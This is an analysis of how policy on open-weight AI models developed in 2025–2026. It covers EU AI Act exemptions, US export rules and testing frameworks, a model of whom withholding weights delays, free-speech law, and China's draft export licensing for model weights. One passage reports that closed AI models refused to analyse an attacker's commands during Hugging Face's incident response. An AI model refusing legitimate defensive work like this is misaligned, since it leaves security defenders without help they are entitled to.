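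The guidelines also give foreign developers a reason to keep their models out of Europe. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that a developer that clearly excludes distribution in the EU may avoid the duties, which then fall on whichever company brings the model into the EU. A licence that bars European users could therefore be a response to the Act, but it could equally reflect concerns about privacy or copyright.

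Such a withdrawal would mainly affect diffusion, since the developer would still have the model and researchers elsewhere could still build on it. European researchers would lose legal access, much as Allied scientists lost German journals in 1914, though they might still find the weights. Özcan and colleagues point out that licence terms are hard to enforce once weights are public.

A developer's explanation for releasing or withdrawing a model would be weak evidence of the Act's effect. A company that wants looser rules has a motive to blame the Act for a withdrawal it had already planned, and one that wants good relations with the Commission might credit the exemption for a release it would have made anyway.

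Licence changes would be better evidence of whether the exemption matters. If it does, developers of models below 10^25 FLOP should have started dropping user limits and bans on commercial use after July 2025, while developers of models above that threshold should not have. An economist could compare the two groups' licences before and after that date. The sample would be small, because few companies train models above the threshold, and some developers may limit their training compute to stay below it. An unusually large number of models just under the threshold would be a sign of this.

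The study would also have to account for public funding. According to the Council of the EU, the Commission has set aside €50 million for open AI models through Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. That would pay for at most a few training runs at the 10^25 threshold, but it could matter a lot to a small European laboratory. Unlike the exemption, a grant pays for research before anyone can copy the result, so it can increase openness without relying on the developer's future profits.

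## How the United States considered restricting open weights

The European Union places fewer requirements on developers who publish their weights, while officials in the United States have debated since 2023 whether to let developers publish them at all. US officials have studied restrictions, proposed some and threatened others, but no federal rule has stopped a developer from publishing a model's weights. The government did restrict some AI models in June 2026, but those models were closed.

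The American case can therefore help show whom a ban on open weights would delay and whether the threat of a ban changes what developers release, but it can't show how a ban would affect the pace of AI.

### Proposals that spared published weights

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order asking the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) invited public comments. One reply, the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), argued that open models increase competition among developers and that the Constitution limits the government's power to stop people from publishing them. The NTIA reported in July 2024 that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks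 grew.

California's legislature went further that summer with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. Open developers objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. A requirement that covered every copy would in effect have banned open weights.

Legislators narrowed the duty to copies that the developer still controlled, but the bill still applied to open models, which provoked an intense backlash, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, so the veto doesn't show that the objection about open weights was decisive.

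In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule that required licences for advanced chips and closed AI models, as the magazine Reason explained. For models, the rule covered weights that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but exempted any weights that the developer had published. The Commerce Department justified the exemption by saying that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being, according to the online essay *The Open Weight Paradox*. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that the exemption also had a practical reason, because nobody can contain the spread of weights after publication.

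As written, the rule rewarded openness, since a developer could avoid the licence by publishing its model's weights. But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department told its officials not to enforce the rule. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed the control on closed weights, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covers only access to chips and does not mention model weights.

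By then President Donald Trump's administration had come out in favour of open-weight models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan also supported wider access to computing power and called for stricter enforcement of the limits on chip exports. The administration was therefore encouraging the spread of American models while trying to hold back foreign developers.

### Closed models restricted and open models exempted

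On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, so that officials can test them for national security risks. "Trusted partners" also get early access, to strengthen the computer security of critical infrastructure, according to the text in the Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days. The final version states that the programme is neither mandatory nor a licensing scheme, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

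Ten days later the government went much further and ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company replied that the technique had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The directive was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it, according to the legal site Lawfare. Soon afterwards OpenAI agreed to let the government approve each customer for its newest model, GPT-5.6, the newspaper Dawn reported.

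Both companies already kept these models' weights private, so the restrictions reduced access to the models without making the companies less open. The most likely effect on research was inside Anthropic, because the order also applied to its foreign employees. If AI help caused most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's work, as METR guessed, researchers who lost access to the best models would have worked more slowly. The Commerce Department later eased the block, so any slowdown was probably small.

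The argument then moved to open models. On 16 July the Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models, and published the weights eleven days later. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build it, and that the Treasury Secretary raised the prospect of sanctions. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

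The White House ultimately decided to exempt American companies' open-weight models from its new testing framework, Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. Under the framework, which the White House described to AI companies in a private meeting on 4 August, only closed American models with the most advanced hacking skills would go through the voluntary tests. Chinese open-weight models would also be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

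Both accounts rely on unnamed people familiar with the discussions. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check the exemption against an official text. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said publicly that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which fits the reports but doesn't confirm them. The exemption may also be temporary, because open models that make a sudden leap in ability could still face review, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

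If the reports are right, the framework slightly disadvantages closed developers, as the EU's paperwork does. They may have to wait up to 30 days before releasing a model, while open developers don't. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on Epoch's usual measure, so a full 30-day wait could cut the gap between released products by about a quarter if open developers work independently. If they copy closed models after release, their models would also arrive a month later, and the gap would stay the same. Either way, the closed laboratory can use its new model for research while it waits, so the frontier would barely slow down.

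A month's delay is also unlikely to persuade a leading laboratory to publish its weights. In Qiu and colleagues' theory, the developer of a strong model would rather pay a moderate penalty than give up the revenue it earns by keeping the model closed.

Since August, the government has put more pressure on the resources Chinese developers use than on the models they publish. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, in response to the accusations of copying. However, the November export rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*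 (2026).

The chip rule could reduce openness, even though it doesn't mention it, because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models and need chips to train them. By late November, these developers faced a "dire future" as they lost access to both chips and American models, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. If that proves right, the rule could remove more open models from the market than some of the proposals to restrict weights would have.

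### What each side claimed about innovation

The main statement in favour of open models was Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July with more than 200 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. It asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, saying such restrictions would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. It argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and that the resulting competition leads to more innovation and lower prices.

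The letter's evidence is the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The letter cites no studies or figures. Like the programming contests, this history is a better guide to adapting finished models than to frontier research. Most of the letter's argument concerns how widely AI spreads through the economy, which it says will matter more to America's leadership than any one frontier model.

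Many of the signatories also stand to gain, because free models increase demand for what they sell, such as Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud services. Their support is therefore weak evidence for the argument, though the argument could still be right.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He accepted that open weights widen access and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. He disagreed with the letter's claims about safety and doubted that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he feared that a capable model could quickly help someone make a dangerous virus, while defences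 would take years to build.

Instead of a ban, Amodei proposed limits on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. The tests would apply to closed models too, but they would still put outside pressure on openness. Open developers may find them harder to pass, as with the EU's duties, and that could keep more of their models off the market.

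Amodei's case for chip controls does concern the pace of AI, but only as an argument for slowing developers in China. He argued that China makes too few advanced chips of its own to build more powerful models than the United States, because performance depends so heavily on computing power (reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights*, 2026). He did not estimate how open weights affect research in general. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it sells closed models. Amodei denied that he wanted protection from competitors and pointed out that he opposed a ban that would have provided it.

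Neither side addressed the effect on investment, which is central to Bostrom's question. According to The Straits Times, the release of Kimi K3 undermined investors' confidence in the American lead and raised doubts about the billions going into data centres. If investors do spend less, that would be the crowding-out in Saint-Paul's first model. So far there is evidence that investors are worried, but nobody has shown that the release led any company to cut its research budget.

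### The shift to open models on OpenRouter

Restrictions on closed models could drive customers to open ones, even without any rule about publishing weights. Dawn linked growing interest in open models to the June restrictions. It cited figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many AI models. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026.

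The timing of the order to Anthropic doesn't fit the 22-point fall well. The order came on 12 June, about nine-tenths of the way through the first half of the year, so if the fall was steady, about 20 points of it came before the order. A sudden drop in late June is possible, but two figures six months apart can't show whether one happened.

Price is a more likely cause of most of the fall. Dawn itself notes that open models were already gaining users because closed ones kept getting more expensive. The Chinese developer Z.ai also released GLM-5.2, a strong open model, the day after the order, and some customers would have tried it even if Fable 5 had still been available.

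The figures also measure the share of three companies, which is not quite the same as the share of closed models, because Google and OpenAI publish some open models and other companies sell closed ones. OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, while a large company with a direct contract may take months to switch, so the figures probably exaggerate the shift in the whole market. Use of all three companies' models could also be rising even as their combined share falls.

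Daily figures for the weeks around 12 June would be a much better test, especially if they showed whether customers who had been using Fable 5 moved to an open model, another Anthropic model or a different closed developer's model. A clear move to open models would be evidence of diffusion, but it could affect the pace of advance only indirectly, for example if Anthropic lost enough revenue to cut its research.

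### Who has to wait when a developer withholds weights

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) sets out a mathematical model of what happens when a developer keeps a powerful AI system to itself. The developer has already built the system and is deciding how to release it. Withholding it delays each group of outsiders only until they get a substitute, which they can eventually do by building their own, stealing the weights, distilling the original or downloading a rival's release.

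Commey distinguishes three groups. *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as foreign intelligence agencies, have the means to look for substitutes. *Defenders* are the many people who maintain and protect computer systems, often with little money. *Opportunistic attackers* would misuse a model only if it were easy to get.

Each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate λ per year (this λ has nothing to do with the exponent in the accounting model). The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute after t years is

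1 − e^(−λt)

Commey discounts future access at a rate ρ because earlier access is worth more. Compared with immediate release, withholding deprives a group of 1/(λ + ρ) discounted years of access, so the group with the lower λ always loses more. In Commey's illustrative example, λ is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, and ρ is 0.35, so defenders lose more.

| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
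|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a substitute | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance of having one within a year | 61% | 50% |
| Discounted years of access lost | 0.77 | 0.95 |

With these numbers, withholding the model hurts defenders more than the adversaries it is meant to stop. Commey did not estimate the rates from data, so the table illustrates the argument but does not show that it holds for any real model.

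The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, because release then helps adversaries more. With λ at 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much to what adversaries can be expected to have after a year as it adds for defenders. If the model is several times as useful for attack as for defence, adversaries may gain more even when they find substitutes faster.

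Opportunistic attackers matter most in deciding whether to release a model's weights. They have almost no substitutes for the model, so release gives them nearly its full benefit. If they would do enough harm with it, withholding the weights is the better policy, however quickly sophisticated adversaries could get around the restriction. Release also can't be undone, which is a reason against it when there is a small chance of a very large loss.

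To see how much these factors matter, Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, and giving defenders early access before publishing was best in 31%. Permanent control was best in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. When Commey allowed the assumptions to vary more widely, the share for permanent control rose to 32%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities.

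Early access for defenders resembles the arrangement for trusted partners in Trump's executive order. In Commey's example, selected defenders take about five months on average to put a new model to use. Commey's formula gives them about an 18% chance of doing so within a 30-day window and before an adversary gets a substitute. The 90-day window in earlier drafts of the order would have raised this to a little over 40%.

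The model represents groups of people rather than countries, but its substitutes include foreign releases, and the rates for different sources add up. Suppose that adversaries' rate of 0.95 consists of 0.70 from foreign open models and 0.25 from everything else, while defenders' rate of 0.70 consists of 0.65 and 0.05, respectively. If only the United States withholds its weights, both groups wait between 1 and 1.5 years on average, as in the table. If other countries also stop publishing, the average wait rises to 4 years for adversaries and 20 years for defenders. This split is invented, but it shows why one country's restriction could achieve little while its rivals keep publishing. That is why it matters that China proposed its own controls on AI exports in October 2026 (ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026)).

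A foreign model is a substitute only for people who can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which rules out most small organisations. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack on its systems, the closed models it tried refused to analyse the attacker's commands. Hugging Face finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This supports the letter's claim that defenders need open models, but it is a single incident, and Hugging Face had far more expertise than most defenders.

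Commey's analysis starts after the AI model has been built, so it leaves out the effect on research spending. But its reasoning about substitutes also applies to researchers. A large foreign laboratory with its own models would lose little if American developers withheld their weights, while a university group that depends on published models would lose much more. Gross found a similar divide between government contractors and outsiders under wartime secrecy orders. An American ban would therefore mainly delay small groups that could not switch to Chinese weights.

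### Whether the threats changed any release

There is no good evidence that any of these American proposals changed an open-weight release. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights while the US government was still debating what to do about them. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August, the month of the reported exemption, but must have started building the model well before then. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models only weeks after the AI Action Plan of 2025, so it must also have started building them well before the plan came out.

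The companies that changed their plans were selling closed models. Ramkumar reported that Anthropic withdrew two models and that OpenAI delayed its latest tools while the White House finished the testing framework.

The threats could still have had unseen effects. A company that dropped an open release for fear of a ban would have little reason to announce it, and venture capitalists may have turned down start-ups that planned to publish their weights. But the threats were brief and often contradictory. Officials talked about restricting open models in July and had reportedly exempted them by early August. A developer that takes many months to plan and train a model would have been unwise to change its plans each time.

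### What free-speech law might prevent

A lasting American ban would also have to survive in court. The First Amendment protects speech, and judges are especially suspicious of *prior restraint*, which means requiring permission before someone can publish. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission to share an encryption algorithm, and it refused for both his paper and his source code. A district court held that both were speech and that the restriction was unconstitutional, as Lawfare recounts.

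Model weights are a harder case than source code because people can write and read source code, while weights are billions of numbers produced by training that mean almost nothing to a reader. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, though they still regard a restriction on releasing open models as a form of prior restraint. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the status of weights unclear but recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections.

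Critics cited the Bernstein case to raise a First Amendment objection to California's bill. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written for Lawfare by a group of legal scholars who disagreed about whether the bill was a good idea, called the objection "quite weak." No court has settled how the First Amendment applies to weights.

Export law already favours openness to some extent, because it exempts software that is widely available to the public. According to the Harvard Law Review, this exemption reflects free-speech values. To restrict open weights through export controls, the government would probably have to change the exemption or argue that it does not cover them. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the government would also have to act before the weights are published.

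Research papers have much firmer legal protection than weights. Mark and Scher describe government classification of AI research as a classic prior restraint. The United States could more easily impose secrecy on finished models than on the methods for building them. Under a rule restricting only weights, small companies and universities would lose models to adapt, while rival laboratories could still read any method that a developer chose to publish. The rule would probably slow diffusion more than progress at the frontier.

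## How China moved from backing open models to drafting export controls

Chinese developers may soon need a licence to publish a model's weights, which American developers can still do without government permission. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed licensing exports of the country's most advanced AI technology, including the weights of its largest models. They also promised automatic licences for open releases, so the rule could add little more than paperwork. The United States has no example of a leading developer that wanted to publish its weights and could not, but China would have one if the ministries ever refused such a developer a licence.

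### Why Chinese developers gave their weights away

DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and most of China's leading developers now publish weights too. Their main reasons seem to have been commercial. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes these developers as fast followers that gave up revenue and gained trust, a recognised brand and users around the world. A follower gives up less than the leader would, because few customers pay a high price for the second-best model. In Qiu and colleagues' theory, too, the developer of a weak model earns more by opening it.

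A shortage of chips was probably another reason. A developer with few chips can't serve customers all over the world, but if it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own chips. Outsiders will also do some of the testing and adaptation that the developer lacks the resources for.

The government also encouraged openness. Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, calls open-sourcing a key part of the Chinese leadership's AI strategy. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies already work under strict content controls and a licensing regime, so they have good reason to please officials. But neither account describes an order to release models openly or a penalty for keeping them closed.

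American limits on chip exports were outside pressure, but they restricted computing power, not what companies could publish. Many Chinese companies chose openness at the same time in 2025 and early 2026, but they mostly did so independently. China's rapid progress in that period therefore can't show what a rule requiring openness would do.

If Chinese developers released their models openly because they were behind, they should start closing their best models as they catch up, whatever the government does. Attributing a later closure to export controls requires ruling out this explanation first.

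### The government considers limits

Officials began discussing restrictions in June 2026. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce led closed-door talks about foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a 21 July *Financial Times* report that the ministry was consulting companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

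That month President Xi Jinping gave a speech backing both openness and control, which was compatible with almost any of these options. He had linked protecting technology to national security long before. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, he argued that China could safeguard its key technologies only by strictly protecting intellectual property. Publishing a model's weights gives away some of that property, and this matters more once the model is among the best in the world.

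The ministries chose a tool they already had, a catalogue of controlled exports that they have revised regularly since 2001. According to the translation in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), it contains a list of technologies that nobody may export and a much longer list of technologies that companies can export subject to restrictions. Most of the recent additions concerned rare earths, magnets and batteries, where China leads the world in production. In 2020 the government added algorithms, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business.

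### What the draft would prohibit and what it would license

Announcement 48 of 2026 would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 6 of the AI technologies would be prohibited from export and 17 restricted. The table lists the main ones, based on Colville and National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026).

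| | Prohibited | Restricted (licence needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Models trained on "core data" | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of the most advanced models |
| Agents, which carry out tasks on their own | Advanced agents meant mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems | Other agents above set levels of ability |
| Computer security | Tools that generate and alter malicious code | Tools that find vulnerabilities |
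| Hardware | | New AI chip designs; technology for clusters of over 10,000 AI chips |

For open models, the entry on core technology matters most. It applies to a model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on public evaluations at the time of export.

The entry covers a model's weights, key checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture, and techniques for training a model or running it faster. The Chinese draft therefore applies to methods as well as finished models, while the American debate was mainly about weights.

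Reports differ on whether a model must also have been trained on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The Straits Times says the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on such data. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), ChinaTalk and National Law Review list the data and the tests as separate grounds for control.

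The details that Jincheng Tongda & Neal take from the official annex support the second reading. A model is exempt from the important-data entry if such data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer meets several safety conditions, or if the important data was lawfully public. The lawyers point out that these exceptions don't apply to the entry on core technology. A developer that used no important data could therefore still need a licence because of its model's size. On the newspaper's reading, it could have avoided the size test by leaving that data out.

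### The tests applied to real models

As of 20 October, no Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP and four had reached two trillion parameters, according to Epoch estimates that ChinaTalk cites.

| Model | 10^26 FLOP? | 2 trillion parameters? | Global top ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | No | Yes | Not needed |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | No | Yes | Not needed |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max | No | Yes | Not needed |
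| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | No | Yes | Not needed |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | No | No | Yes, if usage on OpenRouter counts |

The first two tests give different answers because of how Chinese developers build large models. In a design called *mixture of experts*, a model uses only a small part of its network for each piece of text. The name of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total, with about 95 billion active at a time. A common rule of thumb is

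training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

If Alibaba trained this model on 35 trillion tokens, for example, it would have used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly Epoch's estimate for the largest Chinese training runs. Reaching 10^26 would take about 175 trillion tokens. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, training on 35 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer short of computing power can therefore build a very large model with only some parameters active and stay far below the compute limit, so at present the parameter test mostly determines which models the rules cover.

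The ranking test is the hardest to predict because the draft does not name a ranking body, and a model can qualify through its overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. Colville notes that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter in October. If officials accept that ranking, a smaller and cheaper model could need a licence because it is popular.

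A new model also has no rank until people have tried it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 eleven days before it published the weights, which would have given ranking sites time to rank it. A developer that published the weights on the day it announced the model might avoid this test, unless officials used the rank of an earlier version.

The draft would not affect weights that are already public, such as Kimi K3's, because it excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Moonshot might still need a licence to give a foreign company the unpublished code it used to train the model.

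Future models are more exposed to export controls. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai have models with around a trillion parameters or more, and ChinaTalk expects their next models to pass two trillion. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion.

### Registration now and licences later

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, even if the export was already under way. The requirement applies when a company sells covered technology abroad, when it licenses the technology for use abroad, and when the technology's owner comes under foreign control. Companies have to work out for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

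Because foreign control triggers the rule, companies would find it hard to escape by moving abroad. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed. ChinaTalk points out that under the new rules, the government could stop a similar sale through export controls.

For now, registration requires only a filing, not approval, according to National Law Review. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* summarises a state broadcaster's report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. If the report is right, registration delayed them by days at most. However, the broadcaster has a reason to show the system working smoothly, and a start-up might wait longer than two leading companies.

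Once the ministries finalise the catalogue, the first open release of a covered model would need a licence. The Ministry of Commerce said that open releases would qualify for automatic licences, so companies could export almost as soon as they reported (answers reproduced in IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). It presented this as support for open-source innovation.

Colville notes that China does not yet have a procedure for automatic technology licences. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days. If technology licences took as long, the two-week wait would hardly matter, because the best open models already trail closed ones by about four months.

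Under the ordinary procedure, a company exporting restricted technology must obtain a letter of intent before serious negotiations with the buyer, and later an export licence. A developer that posts its weights for everyone has no buyer, so the ministries will have to write a new procedure for open releases. The conditions they attach will determine whether the licence is automatic in practice. Colville expects open releases to continue much as before, but points out that the government could later use the licences to delay, block or steer them.

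The public consultation closed on 15 November, and as of late November no final rules seem to have followed. So far the pressure on developers comes from registration and from what they expect the licences to involve.

### How developers could avoid a licence

The catalogue excludes public technology, so a developer that publishes a large model's weights before the catalogue takes effect never needs a licence for them. ChinaTalk expects this incentive to bring releases forward. DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently, four days after the announcement, but may have planned the date long before.

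A rush would produce many open releases before the deadline and fewer afterwards. Comparing only those two periods would overstate how much the rule reduced openness, because some of the drop would come from developers publishing a few months early. Foreign users would get the models sooner, but the models would be no better and might be less thoroughly tested.

A developer could also stay just under the threshold by building a model with, say, 1.9 trillion parameters. Making a mixture-of-experts model slightly smaller might sacrifice little performance. But the ranking test limits the benefit, because a smaller model that reached a global top ten would need a licence anyway. Staying under the threshold would also become a bigger disadvantage as competitors moved to models of 5 or 10 trillion parameters.

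A developer could also keep its full model at home, sell foreigners access to it over the internet, and publish a small model distilled from it. The Ministry of Commerce said that offering access through an API, an app or a website would not count as exporting a restricted model, and neither would releasing "lightweight" versions that run on users' own devices. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that the ministry has not defined "lightweight", so a company can't rely on the label.

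A Chinese developer subject to export controls could not publish a model's full weights for Chinese users only, because anyone abroad could download them too. It would have to share them privately with Chinese companies and universities, much as Breit's committee passed withheld papers to selected American physicists in 1940. Chinese researchers who received the weights would lose little, but foreign researchers and all other Chinese researchers would lose access.

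### Less help from abroad or more money for research

If licensing makes Chinese developers less open, foreigners would probably contribute less to their progress. Outsiders adapt Chinese models, find faults in them and write software to run them. Foreign laboratories, which have been free to use methods such as DeepSeek's memory-saving technique, would have access to fewer new ones. With fewer people able to build on each result, AI would advance more slowly inside and outside China.

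Export controls could instead speed up AI progress by helping Chinese companies earn revenue they gave up by releasing open models. A foreign business that now runs Qwen on its own computers for free might pay Alibaba for access if it could not download the next version. Alibaba could spend that income on research. American developers might gain too, because they would face fewer free competitors.

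The extra income speeds up research only if the company can buy what it needs, and Chinese developers are short of chips as well as money. In the accounting model, suppose losing outside help lowers productivity by 5%. The extra income might be enough to raise research effort by 10%, but if chips are scarce, effort might rise by only 3%, which is too little to make up for the lost productivity.

| Increase in research effort | Change in pace if λ = 0.5 | Change in pace if λ = 1 |
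|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 0 | about +5% |
| 3% | about −4% | about −2% |

In this invented example, extra revenue can make up for the lost help only if the company can use it to get more computing power. Selling access to a model also uses chips that the company could have used for experiments, while customers who download the weights use their own chips. So during a chip shortage, licensing seems more likely to slow Chinese developers than to speed them up.

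The extra revenue may not appear, because a foreign customer who can't download a Chinese model could switch to an American open-weight one, as in Commey's account of substitutes. If the ministries do approve every open release within days, companies will share as much as before, and neither prediction will apply.

### Comparing models on either side of the line

Once the catalogue takes effect, economists could compare models above and below two trillion parameters, much as they could with the EU's compute threshold. Subtracting the change in openness among small models from the change among large ones would remove influences that affected both groups equally.

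With so few large models, however, a single release decision could change the result substantially. Suppose developers published the weights of three of the four large models before the rule and two of the next four after it, while the share for smaller models fell from 90% to 85%. The estimated effect would be a fall of 20 percentage points, but one company changing its mind about one model could have caused all of it. Measuring the number of days between a model's first public use and the release of its weights would be more sensitive, because it would also show delays.

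The smaller models are not a clean comparison group either. Some will need a licence because of the ranking test, and others will be small only because their developers wanted to avoid needing a licence. Researchers could exclude highly ranked models and those just under two trillion parameters, though this would make the sample even smaller. They would also need to start the "before" period no later than early 2026, because some companies knew by July that controls were possible.

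Developers may also stop releasing the weights of large models sooner than those of small ones for commercial reasons, as Qiu and colleagues' theory predicts. Comparing Chinese models with open-weight models of similar size from other countries would help separate this effect from that of export controls, because developers elsewhere have the same commercial incentive to withhold weights but don't need a Chinese licence.

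This evidence would show whether the rule changed openness and how much follow-on work it prevented, but it would show much less about how fast AI advances. The same companies build large and small models and use what they learn from one in the other, so a rule that slowed their research would slow progress on both. To measure the effect on pace, researchers would have to compare Chinese developers with similar developers elsewhere, who no longer have the same access to chips.

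### An American chip rule in the same months

On 19 November, four days after the Chinese consultation closed, the US began requiring licences for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across several. Centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue.

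Companies that train the largest models need the most computing power, so the American rule will probably do the most harm to developers above the Chinese threshold. If fewer large open-weight models appear in 2027, the cause could be Chinese licensing or a shortage of chips to train them.

Losing chips could also make a developer more open. The Chinese draft lets a developer serve foreign customers through an API without a licence, but the developer needs enough chips to run the model for them. Without those chips, it may be able to reach those customers only by publishing the weights. The American rule could therefore hide a fall in openness caused by the Chinese one, or make it look larger than it was.

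The cleanest comparison would use models that finished training before 19 November but whose weights were still private when the Chinese catalogue took effect. The American rule could not have changed these models' size or quality, though it could still affect whether their developers had enough chips to sell access. There may be only a few such models, and outsiders rarely know when a training run ended.

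The Chinese government will have better data than anyone else. It asks exporters to explain, on its registration form, any export they make without a contract, and ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open releases. If so, the Ministry of Commerce will have a dated record of the covered models that companies planned to publish, which it could compare with those they eventually published.
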